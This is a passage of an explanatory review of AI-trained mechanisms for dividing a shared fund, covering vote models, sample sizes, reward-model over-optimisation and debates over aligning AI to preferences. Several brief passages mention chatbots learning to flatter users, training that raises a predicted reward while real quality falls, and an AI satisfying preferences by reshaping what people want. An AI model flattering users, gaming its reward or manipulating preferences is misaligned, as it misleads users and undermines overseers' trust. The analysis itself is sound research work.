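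Lindbeck and Weibull's *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (1987) applied this kind of model to two parties that move money between social groups. It showed that an equilibrium, in which neither party can gain by changing its offer, exists if voters' party preferences vary enough in ways the parties cannot predict. Without such variation, a party can often beat its rival's offer by taking money from one group to win over the others. Coughlin's 1991 paper of the same title found that only a few assumptions separate Lindbeck and Weibull's model from an earlier one by Coughlin, which gives the exact distribution of income for an important special case. Banks and Duggan's *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections* brought together much of this literature and proved general results that link the outcome of such elections to a weighted sum of voters'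 benefits.

The theory fits HCRM only approximately, since HCRM trained against a fixed rival that could not respond, but it explains why "maximising votes" is not a neutral goal. These models give more weight to people whose votes respond more readily to money, and being easily swayed does not give someone a moral claim to more of it. HCRM's weights also come from voting behaviour. Koster and colleagues divided by endowment because that predicted votes, and they never argued that a poor player's coin ought to count five times as much as a rich player's. Once the formula became the reward, a statistical finding about voters served as a principle for dividing money. The players never had a chance to vote on that principle, though many people would accept it because a coin probably means more to someone who has 2 than to someone who has 10.

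### How well the formula predicted real votes

The preprint by Koster and colleagues lists the share of votes that HCRM won from virtual players in each condition. The table shows these shares alongside those it won from people, all as percentages.

| Coins per tail player | Against strict egalitarian: predicted / actual | Against libertarian: predicted / actual | Against liberal egalitarian: predicted / actual |
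|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.5 / 56.8 | 60.6 / 62.2 | 51.3 / 46.0 |
| 4 | 61.7 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 66.7 | 51.0 / 51.8 |
| 6 | 64.4 / 62.8 | 53.0 / 58.3 | 51.6 / 58.2 |
| 8 | 64.2 / 68.8 | 52.3 / 57.5 | 51.5 / 51.1 |
| 10 | 67.5 / 70.7 | 52.1 / 59.8 | 51.9 / 64.5 |

The simulation predicted that HCRM would win all 15 comparisons, and it won 14. The average error was about 5 percentage points, which is reasonable given that chance alone would typically produce errors of about 4 points in the smaller groups. HCRM lost to the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal condition, where the simulation predicted it would get 51.3 percent of the vote and it got 46.0 percent. HCRM had trained against this rule, so its reward during training reflected a narrow majority that it didn't get from human voters.

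The predictions against that rival also barely vary, ranging from 51.0 to 51.9 percent, while the real results range from 46.0 to 64.5 percent. When all four players had 10 coins, HCRM did nearly 13 points better than predicted, which is unlikely to be chance. It also did better than predicted against the libertarian rule in every condition. People evidently liked something about HCRM that the simulation did not capture.

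The fault could lie with the vote formula or with the virtual players, because wrongly predicting what people contribute also produces wrong payouts. A regression on the real votes helps separate the two because it uses the payments people actually received. Koster and colleagues ran one on HCRM's contests with the three standard rules and with the mechanism trained on rational players. They tried to predict each vote from three differences between the two games: the player's payout relative to endowment, their payout in coins, and the group's total contributions.

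Relative payout was the only one of the three that reliably predicted votes in all four contests, which supports the choice of formula. The preprint also calls it the strongest predictor every time, but its statistics contradict this. The payout in coins had a clearer effect against the libertarian rule (a *t* statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.5 for relative payout) and the liberal egalitarian rule (5.3 compared with 4.2). A *t* statistic measures the size of an effect relative to the uncertainty in its estimate. If people respond to the number of coins as well as to the multiple of their endowment, the five-to-one ratio is too steep, and HCRM undervalued the head player's vote.

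Players also favoured HCRM over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules by more than the three differences can explain. Regressions that included inequality or the other players' payouts fitted the votes less well, which suggests that the extra preference did not come from concern for equality or for how the others fared.

After voting, players also compared the two referees on questions such as which was fairer, which encouraged more collaboration and which would lead to everyone doing better. Every answer except the one about leniency helped to predict the vote. The strongest predictor by far was which referee players thought would help them do better individually. Its *t* statistic was about 26, while those of the other predictors were above 4. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested.

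That is probably right, but the figure of 26 makes the case look stronger than it is. Players had just voted on which referee they wanted for four more paid rounds, so asking about their own prospects comes close to asking them to vote again. People also tend to believe that their choices will turn out well for them. The answers can't show how many players would have given up money for a rule they considered fairer, because nobody asked them to make that trade.

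### An AI trained to maximise earnings

Researchers can measure how much money people end up with and train the AI to increase it, instead of predicting votes. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) did this in their shared-pool game, where the pool holds up to 200 units. In each round, players keep part of what the mechanism offers them and return the rest to the pool, where the returned amount grows by 40 percent. If everyone keeps 29 percent, the pool can last forever. Anyone who keeps more gains at the others' expense, and if everyone keeps more, the pool shrinks.

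The researchers trained virtual players on 537 human games and then trained a mechanism to maximise the total that the players kept over 40 rounds, counting each unit equally whoever received it. Unlike HCRM, this mechanism had a memory.

In the first experiment, 160 groups each played under one of four mechanisms. Equal division usually led to rapid collapse, and only 5 percent of those games reached the last round with all four players taking part. Offers that were half equal and half proportional raised this to 30 percent. The proportional rule produced the highest total earnings of the hand-made rules, despite driving players out of the game. Players earned about 150 percent more under the AI's mechanism than under the proportional rule. The AI's mechanism also produced less inequality, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4, although its reward contained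 no term for equality.

It achieved this partly by punishing people briefly. A player who returned too little typically received nothing for one to five rounds and then got a generous offer, which gave them something to return. The mechanism was also stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was full. The simple rule that the researchers wrote afterwards copies this second habit. If *R* is the size of the pool and *c* is what a player returned in the last round, each player is offered

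$$w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

When the pool is full, *w* is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. *w* falls to about 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so the rule is almost entirely proportional until the pool has nearly recovered. The researchers tried many exponents on virtual players and kept the one that produced the highest earnings.

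In a second experiment, with 40 groups per mechanism, the simple rule and the AI both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule. The researchers found no clear difference in total earnings between the simple rule and the AI, but the simple rule was more equal. For a third experiment, they retrained the AI on 990 games and compared it with the simple rule in 80 groups each. Players earned somewhat more under the AI, and the simple rule was again more equal. A fourth experiment tested whether the AI's success depended on players being new to the game. Groups played three games in a row, and total earnings rose from the first to the third under the AI but fell under the proportional rule.

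In the second and third experiments, players also rated the mechanism they had played under, and they clearly preferred the simple rule, although another mechanism earned people more money. They rated the simple rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

Each group played under only one of the mechanisms and rated it on a five-point scale, so the ratings don't show that people chose equality over wealth. People who liked the simple rule did not know that other groups had earned more under the AI. The groups also read different explanations. Players under the simple rule read how it would respond to a full or a depleted pool, while players under the AI read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, a message the researchers kept vague on purpose. The simple rule's explanation may therefore account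 for some of its popularity, but the experiment can't show how much.

Self-interest could also account for part of the result. Suppose that one mechanism earns four players 40, 10, 10 and 10 units, and another earns them 16 each. The first has the higher total, 70 compared with 64, but three of the four players earn more under the second. If they all voted for whichever earned them more, the more equal mechanism would win even if nobody cared about equality. When the gains go to a few people, a vote favours the typical player's earnings over the total.

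Neither total earnings nor votes are clearly the right thing to maximise. Total earnings don't measure who gets the money, or whether people understand a rule or feel respected by it. Ratings and votes can pick up those last two, but people can vote only on what they have noticed. Those who rated the AI's mechanism could not see how much poorer they would have been under the proportional rule.

### Should the AI aim at preferences at all?

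Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that people's preferences are the wrong thing to maximise, whatever the formula. Part of their argument is that a preference can mean several things. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish people's "welfare preferences", which concern only their own welfare, from their "all-things-considered preferences", which include moral and social concerns. A training method may collect either kind, or a mixture. Their example is a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might say that they would enjoy such a model, but many of them might also think that it should not exist.

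The same is true of a head player who votes against HCRM because it pays them less, even though they believe it is the fairest way to divide the fund. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) finds this problem in chatbot training too, because a choice between two answers doesn't let people separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public.

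Asking people directly about the public good has its own problems. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries had written about how AI should behave. Forty-nine percent asked for truthfulness, and no more than a quarter asked for any other value. Even those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted claims to come with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. Four people dividing a fund could easily disagree as much about what "fair" means.

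The best-known theoretical argument for adding up preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His theorem shows that if people and the AI all choose consistently under uncertainty, and the AI prefers any option that everyone prefers, then the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's benefits. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who did not know which person they would be should treat each possibility as equally likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that comparing one person's benefit with another's already requires a moral judgement, which the mathematics cannot supply. HCRM illustrates their point, since its weights came from a regularity in pilot data.

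They would keep preferences as evidence about people's values but stop treating them as the target. In their view, an AI should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. This is a form of contractualism, the view that rules are justified if each person affected has good reason to accept them. It could give some people a veto. Copyright holders, for example, might be able to block a use of their work that most users would enjoy.

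One objection is that people may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an AI could follow the standards people would hypothetically agree on, that agreeing on a few principles is easier than ranking every outcome, and that people who disagree can often use separate AI systems. Separate systems don't help with a shared fund, where one rule has to apply to everybody. Hypothetical agreement requires someone to decide what people would have agreed to, which gives that person much of the power that a vote was supposed to spread. A group that has to divide its money by the end of the round can at least get a decision from a vote.

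In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) raise a different objection to preferences. They think even coherent, widely shared preferences often harm the societies that hold them. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable, and chatbots that learned to flatter users because users reward agreement. They propose a fixed minimum standard instead, under which an AI should be competent and pursue its task only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. They also reject the contractualist solution, since people with harmful values might negotiate a harmful agreement.

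Critics can answer that democratically agreed norms have a legitimacy that expert-chosen principles lack, and that this minimum reflects one culture's ideals. Kazeev and Phan reply that a legitimate process can still produce a bad norm. They concede that their standard comes from a tradition, but argue that each part of it can be tested without appealing to public opinion. For instance, a factual claim is true or false however many people believe it. This is a good argument for accuracy, but a less convincing one for always giving accuracy priority, which is itself a value judgement.

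Kazeev and Phan's position still allows votes a large role in deciding how to divide a fund. They accept that people can legitimately disagree about many trade-offs, such as growth against conservation, where no outside test shows that one side is right. Whether to pay people by coins contributed or by the fraction of their endowment seems to be such a disagreement. Their minimum standard would stop an AI from lying to players about how it divides the fund, but would not determine which division it should choose.

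*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a worry that applies even to questions well suited to a vote. People form their preferences partly through their dealings with an AI, so a system that only has to satisfy expressed preferences may succeed by changing what people want. The players in the investment game had no opinion about HCRM before they encountered it, and formed one during ten rounds in which it paid them. Nothing suggests that HCRM manipulated anyone, but if it had, a vote after those rounds could not have revealed it.

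Some of these problems are better reasons to change the ballot than to give up on votes. Players could vote before learning whether they will be the head player or a tail player in the following rounds. A selfish voter would then have to consider every position, much as in Harsanyi's argument. Researchers could instead train the AI on players' answers about which referee was fairer, a question Koster and colleagues already asked. Those answers would be closer to a judgement about the common good, but players lose nothing by giving a careless or flattering answer, whereas a vote affects what they earn.

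## How few human games can be enough

A vote on a mechanism is expensive because researchers must pay four people to play two full games before any of them can vote. Koster and colleagues used 4,809 human games to train HCRM. With HCMD-zero, Balaguer and colleagues set out to train a comparable mechanism on fewer games and without choosing a rival for it to train against. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had already trained a robot to do a backflip using only about an hour of human choices.

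The number of human games needed depends on their purpose. Researchers need human data to train a mechanism, to confirm that people prefer it to a rival, and to learn what small groups of voters want. HCMD-zero reduced the human data needed for training. The other two purposes can easily require more people than the training did.

### Seven cycles of play and training

HCMD-zero starts with a neural network whose connections have random strengths, so at first it divides the fund by no particular principle. The researchers then repeat the same steps, recruiting new players each time.

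Groups of four first play two games, both under the current mechanism and with the same endowments, and vote for the game they preferred.

The team then fits its models to all the games collected so far. It started with very small networks for the virtual players, which predict contributions, and enlarged them from the fourth cycle on, when it had more games to fit them to. The vote model scores a game by taking a weighted sum of 120 numbers (the endowment, contribution and payout of four players in each of ten rounds). The team had only 292 votes from the first cycle to fit those weights. To avoid fitting noise, it penalised large weights and set the strength of the penalty by checking predictions on games it had held back.

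Training uses simulated elections between two copies of the mechanism, which start out equally popular. A small change counts as an improvement if it would win one copy votes against the other. Because the opponent is a copy, it gets stronger as the mechanism does, and the contest stays close enough that small changes in payments can still sway most votes. Each update used a batch of 1,000 simulated games. The first six cycles had 2,000 updates each and the last had 10,000, for a total of about 22 million simulated games.

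The team runs simulated elections between all versions of the mechanism so far and stops when the newest no longer beats the older ones by a meaningful margin. This happened after seven cycles. The test uses the same virtual players and vote model as the training, so it can establish that the simulated votes show no further improvement, but not that real people would see none.

The seven cycles each involved between 42 and 101 groups, for a total of 414 groups and 1,656 people. Balaguer and colleagues count 1,242 human games, or three per group, so the total seems to include the game each group played after voting. The study cost about $40,000, and participants earned an average of $18 an hour.

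Finally, new players compared the trained mechanism with the liberal egalitarian rule, which had not been used in training. HCMD-zero won 54.3 percent of the votes overall and at least half in each of the five endowment conditions. The team reports a *p*-value below 0.06, meaning that if voters had no preference overall, a result this lopsided would occur by chance a little less than 6 percent of the time. This narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard. HCRM had won 54.5 percent against the same rule, with much stronger statistical support. In their later review, Tacchetti and colleagues write that HCMD-zero's mechanism was more popular than strong human-made "baseline" policies, but this result is weaker evidence than that suggests, because it is a borderline win over only one rule.

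### Voting between two runs of one mechanism

People's votes can help improve a mechanism even when both of their games used the same one, because people don't play the same way twice. Suppose that in the first game the head player happens to open with 8 coins, the others respond generously, and the fund stays large. In the second game, the same person opens with 2 coins and the others hold back. All four may then vote for the first game. Their votes can't show which mechanism is better, but they show what kind of game people like. The vote model learns to give that kind of game a high score, and training favors mechanisms that produce more such games.

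The vote model is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the weighted sum of a game's 120 numbers as its score. Only the difference between two scores matters, so a vote between identical games would provide no information about the weights. If *P* is the predicted probability of a vote for the first game, the information from the vote is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*) times the square of the difference between the games. A pair that differs twice as much is therefore about four times as informative, provided the outcome is still uncertain. Two games with the same people and the same mechanism will often differ only a little, so many of the 1,656 votes probably carried little information.

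Endowments also cancel out of the formula's difference between the two games, because a player has the same endowment in both. Unless the team divided payouts by endowments beforehand, the vote model has to give an extra coin the same weight for a player with 2 coins per round as for one with 10. Balaguer and colleagues did not build in the earlier finding that payout relative to endowment predicts votes, but their model may have been too simple to learn it.

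Another problem is that the mechanism calculates payments from contributions by a fixed rule within each cycle, so payments can't vary independently of contributions. If people vote for games in which others gave generously, it is hard to tell whether they liked the generosity or the money that followed from it. New cycles help because the mechanism has changed, so the same contributions lead to different payments. This is a good reason to spread the players over several cycles instead of recruiting them all at the start.

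Researchers could get more from each vote by choosing which games to compare. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on chatbots. For each question, a language model wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair a person would choose. The team then requested a choice on the pair where the predictions varied most. For example, when the question was whether a comment was positive or negative, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" was informative, while one between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" would have taught the model nothing. The team also updated its models after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the results of conventional training on 200,000. The choices came from an AI model trained on human feedback, so the reduction could differ with real people. The team projects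 a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but this relies on extending a fitted curve far beyond the data.

A similar approach for HCMD-zero would have people compare two versions of the mechanism, selected because the models predict different winners. But some people would then have to play under a mechanism chosen for the information it provides rather than for their benefit. Balaguer and colleagues warn that even their own method is suitable only where people can safely live under unfinished mechanisms. They suggest training the first version on simulated data, so that nobody has to start with a random one.

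### The claim of a quarter of the data

Balaguer and colleagues write that HCMD-zero learned a mechanism similar to HCRM from about a quarter of the data. The totals do give that fraction (1,242 is 26 percent of 4,809), but they count different things.

Koster and colleagues report that all four players stayed to the end in only 2,491 of the earlier games. In the rest, at least one person dropped out and a program took over, making random choices. Balaguer and colleagues mention this in passing. HCMD-zero used half as many games as the earlier study's complete ones. That comparison slightly understates the earlier study's data, because Koster and colleagues also trained on the choices of people who stayed in incomplete games. If one to three people stayed in each incomplete game, the earlier study had between about 12,300 and 16,900 human trajectories, each the record of one person's choices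 through a whole game. HCMD-zero had 4,968, or 29 to 40 percent as many.

Many of the earlier games were also poorly suited to the task. They came from a series of pilot studies, and only about 1,600 of the 4,809 games used one of the five sets of endowments that appeared in the final elections. The most common set, 10, 5, 4 and 3 coins, was used in 1,271 games but never in the final elections. Nobody tested how well HCRM would have done with fewer games, so the 4,809 that Koster and colleagues had may be far more than they needed.

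For HCMD-zero, Balaguer and colleagues also reused earlier work, including the game, the graph network for the mechanism, the general design of the virtual players and the method for calculating updates. They knew from the start that a mechanism without memory could win this kind of election. A team training a mechanism for a different problem would have to work all this out first, probably with pilot games that aren't counted in the 1,242. Still, HCMD-zero shows that once the game and the networks exist, a few hundred groups can be enough to turn a random mechanism into a competitive one, with no rival to train against and no hand-written formula for votes.

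### When behaviour changes faster than the models

Balaguer and colleagues used cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, to track how quickly their virtual players went out of date as the mechanism changed. On contributions in the fourth cycle, the error of the second cycle's virtual players was 23.3 percent higher than that of the fourth cycle's own, and the error of the third cycle's was 13.8 percent higher.

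Not all of this gap comes from changes in behaviour. The fourth cycle's virtual players were larger networks than the second cycle's, had more than twice as much data, and had trained on the games in question. But the mechanism certainly changed too. Suppose the tail players have 8 coins each and contribute 2, while the head player contributes nothing, which makes a fund of 9.6 coins. In the fourth cycle, the mechanism would have paid the head player about 17 percent of the fund, or 1.6 coins. By the seventh, the share was 6.1 percent, or 0.6 coins. A head player who had adapted to the earlier rule had good reason to behave differently under the later one.

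The team had to decide how long to train the mechanism between collections of human data. More updates move it further from anything people have experienced, so the models' predictions of how people would react become less reliable. With fewer updates, the team needs more cycles and more players. It chose 2,000 updates between collections and 10,000 after the last one. That final stretch was the riskiest, because the last collection had added only 11 percent to the number of votes and the result wasn't tested with real people until the final election.

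The danger is over-optimisation, in which training raises the predicted reward while people's actual opinion of the result gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they could compute the "true" score of any answer. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised language models to score well on those. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the predicted score kept climbing. Training the smaller reward models on more comparisons raised the peak and reduced the later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they predicted choices little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help.

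HCMD-zero had only 1,656 votes, but the threshold of 2,000 doesn't directly apply to it, because a chatbot's reward model has to judge almost any text, while HCMD-zero's vote model had 120 weights to fit. A model also needs less data when it starts with relevant knowledge. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on 500 labelled comparisons and used it to label many more. Conventional training on real labels needed somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of them to do better. HCMD-zero's vote model had no such prior knowledge and had to learn everything from the games.

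How far can training safely go with a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the improvement in a simplified setting, where the true quality of each option is a random draw from a bell curve:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*M* is the number of comparisons, *σ* is the spread in quality among the options, and *p* is the fraction of options relevant to a question. *K* measures how far training has moved the system's behaviour from where it started. The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different options, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every option is relevant, quadrupling the number of comparisons from 1,656 raises the data limit by only 8 percent. This makes it less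 surprising that HCMD-zero could do about as well as HCRM with much less data.

The formula also suggests a stopping point for *K* that grows roughly with the logarithm of the data, so each doubling of the data justifies increasing *K* by only about 0.7. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve closely matched the best scores that the trained systems reached. For the smallest reward model, however, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the experiments are stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. A large AI model made the choices, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

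The closest parallel to HCMD-zero's cycles is a study by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained small language models through four cycles of collecting choices, fitting a reward model and optimising against it, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Pooling the choices from all cycles worked best, and most of the improvement came in the first three. Restarting each cycle from the original language model was safest. When they continued from the latest version, a model that had over-optimised early often failed to recover.

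HCMD-zero pools its data, as Wolf and colleagues would recommend, but it continues training from the latest version of the mechanism. This may have done no harm because the training between collections was short. A full training run took only a few hours on a single graphics processor, so the team could easily have retrained the final mechanism from scratch and checked whether it came out the same.

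### From sampled voters to everyone else

Even a vote model that fits its data perfectly describes only the people who voted. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats this as a problem in learning theory. A designer has a set of candidate policies, which Qiu calls *C*, and sees a random sample *S* of people's answers to yes-or-no questions. The designer wants to know how closely each candidate's support in the sample matches its support in the whole population. Qiu shows that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the two differ by at most *ε* for every candidate at once if

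$$|S| \ge \frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\,\text{VC}(C)\left(\log \text{VC}(C) + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

VC(*C*), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the set of candidates is. It is the largest number of questions for which the set contains a candidate to match every possible combination of answers. A more flexible set makes it easier for a designer to find a candidate that fits the sample by luck. The constant *c* has no stated value, so a reader cannot use the formula to check whether 1,656 votes are enough. The formula does imply that halving the error requires slightly more than four times as many votes, and that doubling VC(*C*) requires slightly more than twice as many.

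The bound has to cover every candidate because the winning candidate's vote share tends to overstate its popularity. Suppose that 20 mechanisms are all exactly as popular as a rival, and each faces it in an election with 100 independent voters. The most successful of the 20 will typically get about 59 percent of the vote by luck, which overstates its support by 9 points. Training a neural network searches through far more than 20 candidates, so votes that helped to train a mechanism can't also prove its popularity.

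Qiu's theorem assumes that the sample comes from the population that will live with the result, and that the questions in the sample resemble those that will arise later. HCMD-zero meets neither condition fully. Its voters came from a crowdsourcing platform, and those in the early cycles judged games under mechanisms the team later discarded.

### How many voters it takes to confirm a win

A final election with new voters avoids the distortion, because the mechanism is fixed before anyone votes. The number of voters then depends mainly on how close the result is. Suppose that a mechanism's true support is 54.3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that this differs from 50 percent, at the usual 5 percent standard, an election needs

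$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.543\times 0.457}}{0.043}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}060$$

independent votes. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent standard and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success.

That number is too low for groups of four, because votes within a group are not independent. If *ρ* is the correlation between the votes of two people in the same group, the required number must be multiplied by 1 + 3*ρ*.

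| Correlation within groups | Votes needed | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,060 | 265 |
| 0.1 | 1,380 | 344 |
| 0.2 | 1,690 | 424 |
| 0.3 | 2,010 | 503 |

HCRM's win over the liberal egalitarian rule gives a rough estimate of the true correlation. If its 1,744 votes had been independent, a share of 54.5 percent would give a *p*-value of about 0.0002. Koster and colleagues, whose test kept each group's votes together, reported a value below 0.002. If the exact value was close to that limit, the correlation was about 0.17, and confirming a share of 54.3 percent would take about 1,600 voters in 400 groups. That is almost as many people as HCMD-zero used in all seven training cycles.

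Balaguer and colleagues do not report how many people voted in their final election. If their test was two-sided, a *p*-value of 0.06 with 54.3 percent support corresponds to about 480 independent votes. Even if 54.3 percent was the true level of support, an election of that size would have had slightly less than a 50 percent chance of reaching significance at the 5 percent level. The election was probably too small to settle how HCMD-zero compares with HCRM, and its borderline result is no sign that HCMD-zero is worse.

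Better data collection during training doesn't reduce the number of votes needed to confirm that one mechanism beats another, and a stronger rival increases it. Confirming a vote share as large as HCRM's 66.2 percent against an equal split takes only about 70 independent votes, but confirming a true share of 51 percent takes nearly 20,000. As researchers test better mechanisms against each other, they should expect to spend more of their budget on elections and less on training.

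### Small groups in a sample of 1,656

An overall majority reveals little about what any particular group of voters wants. A minority that makes up 5 percent of the population would have about 83 members among HCMD-zero's 1,656 players. The margin of error for the share of them who prefer one option is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{83}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points either way. If 55 percent of the 83 voted for a mechanism, its true support in the minority could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 66 percent.

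The investment game contains minorities of this size. One player in four is a head player, and there are five endowment conditions, so if the groups were spread evenly, head players in the most unequal condition made up 5 percent of the sample. The fund depends heavily on their choices because they hold 10 of the group's 16 coins. But each cycle would have included only about 12 of them, and the mechanism changed from one cycle to the next, so even the 83 head players would have been judging seven different mechanisms.

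Reducing the margin of error to 3 points takes about 1,070 members of the minority. When researchers assign the roles, they can get them by running 1,070 groups in the most unequal condition, with 4,280 people in total. But they cannot assign someone a disability, a religion or a low income outside the game. They would need to randomly sample more than 21,000 people to find 1,070 members of such a minority, unless they recruited from the minority directly.

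Some needs may show up only when members of a minority play together. If a random 5 percent of players share a trait, only about 6 of the 414 groups would include two or more of them. A virtual player trained on those games would have almost no examples of how these people respond to each other.

More data also cannot correct a model that assumes all voters have the same preferences. Suppose an extra coin for the poorest player raises a game's score by 1 point for 95 percent of voters and lowers it by 1 point for the other 5 percent. A vote model with a single weight for that coin will estimate the weight at about 0.9. A million votes would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.9, and a mechanism trained on it would still give the poorest player the coin.

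## Using simulated people where human data is missing

Researchers who cannot recruit 21,000 people to hear from a small minority may want to simulate its members instead. Mechanisms such as HCRM already train mostly on simulated people. Studies have used three kinds of simulated people.

Imitators learn from records of what people did, as the virtual players of HCRM and HCMD-zero do. Reward-seeking agents learn without such records how to pursue a goal that a researcher gives them, such as earning coins. The newest kind of simulated person is a language model that reads a description of a particular person and answers as that person would.

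| Substitute | What goes in | What it predicts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Records of people's choices | What similar people would do in a similar situation | Situations unlike those in the records |
| Reward-seeking agent | The rules of the game and an assumed goal | What best serves that goal, after practice | People with other goals, or with no time to learn |
| Language model with a profile | A description of a person and a question in words | An answer to almost any question | People who differ from the stereotype of their group |

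Suppose a new mechanism pays the head player nothing in the first round, although they contributed 8 of their 10 coins. If head players in the records always got money back, an imitator has no examples of how they respond to getting nothing, so its prediction is only a guess. A reward-seeking agent will cut its contribution, even if most real head players would contribute as much again in the next round. A language model will produce a plausible number and perhaps a reason for it, but the number isn't based on how people play this game.

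### Reactions to a mechanism that doesn't exist yet

Whichever substitute they choose, researchers need a model of people to find a good mechanism, but they can check the model only against people's reactions to mechanisms they have already tried. The next election exposes the mistake if the model wrongly predicts that people will like a mechanism, but if it wrongly predicts that they will dislike one, training moves away from that mechanism and nobody ever plays under it, so the mistake stays in the model. Collecting new data in cycles, as the HCMD-zero team did when its players' behaviour shifted, corrects the model only near the mechanisms that training already favours.

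In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about government policy, now called the Lucas critique. A pattern in past data exists partly because people adapted to the policy of the time, so the pattern may disappear when the government changes the policy to exploit it.

Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, and the records come from games under the libertarian rule. The head player contributes 8 coins and the tail players contribute everything, so the fund grows to 22.4 coins. An analyst who treats those contributions as fixed could propose giving the whole fund to the tail players, who would get about 7.5 coins each. But the head player would soon stop contributing. The fund would shrink to 9.6 coins and each tail player would get 3.2, the same as under the libertarian rule. More records of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because everyone in them got back 1.6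 coins for each coin they gave.

Behaviour can also change abruptly when a group has more than one equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour. For example, suppose four players each contribute only if at least three of the four contributed in the previous round. A group that starts with two contributors ends with none, but persuading one more person to contribute in the first round raises the final number to four. An imitator trained only on groups that started with one or two contributors has no examples of success in its training data, and so no basis for predicting the jump.

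Models that infer people's goals from their behaviour have a similar weakness. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the data for such models rarely include what people do outside an equilibrium. If all four players contribute everything in every round, a researcher can't tell from the records whether they are generous or afraid of a penalty.

Reward-seeking agents partly solve this problem because they can learn new behavior under each mechanism the AI considers. But if the agents and the mechanism learn at the same speed, the mechanism is always suited to how the agents behaved a moment ago. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this to two pedestrians who collide because both step aside in the same direction.

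### Two mechanisms that worked on real people

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) solved the pedestrian problem by putting one learning process inside another. In the inner loop, the mechanism stays fixed while four simulated players adjust their contributions over ten steps, each in the direction that raises their own earnings. In the outer loop, the mechanism changes to raise the players' combined earnings over all ten steps. Then new players with random starting contributions replace the old ones, and the process repeats, 5,000 times in all. Because every step counts towards the mechanism's reward, a rule that raises earnings only after players have learned to respond to it scores worse than one that works from the start.

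The team then tested the mechanism on 236 groups of real people, with endowments in the ratio 10 to 5 to 4 to 3. The groups earned more under it than under an equal split, a random split, or payment in proportion to either the coins or the fraction of their endowment that players contributed. The simulated players had therefore been good enough substitutes, although the team had not fitted them to any human data. However, when people dropped out, a program made random choices for them. The researchers later removed those choices, which made up 39 percent of the total, but the people who stayed had still been playing with somebody who contributed at random.

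The Good Shepherd mechanism succeeded, while the mechanism that Koster and colleagues trained on similar self-interested players lost the vote to HCRM. The results probably differ because the mechanisms had different goals. Dividing the fund differently changes the group's total earnings only if it changes how much members contribute. The Good Shepherd mechanism could therefore raise its reward only by getting people to contribute more, and it had to keep the richest player contributing. For that, the simulated players only had to resemble real people in giving more when giving pays. The other mechanism was trained to win votes, so it could gain by taking from the head player. Its simulated players therefore also had to show how much it could take before real head players gave up.

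*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) used imitators instead. Sixteen people occupied the points of a network and played 15 rounds. In each round, a player could cooperate, paying 0.05 units of money per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.10, or defect at no cost. An AI planner then recommended links to make or break, and the players involved could refuse.

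The imitators were very simple. Each had its own baseline tendency to cooperate, which a logistic formula adjusted for its number of neighbours and the number and share of them that had just cooperated. Four more parameters set the chances of accepting different kinds of recommendation. The team fitted the imitators to data from people who had played without the AI planner, either on a fixed network, with random recommendations, or with a rule that grouped cooperators together. It then trained the planner for up to 50 million simulated rounds.

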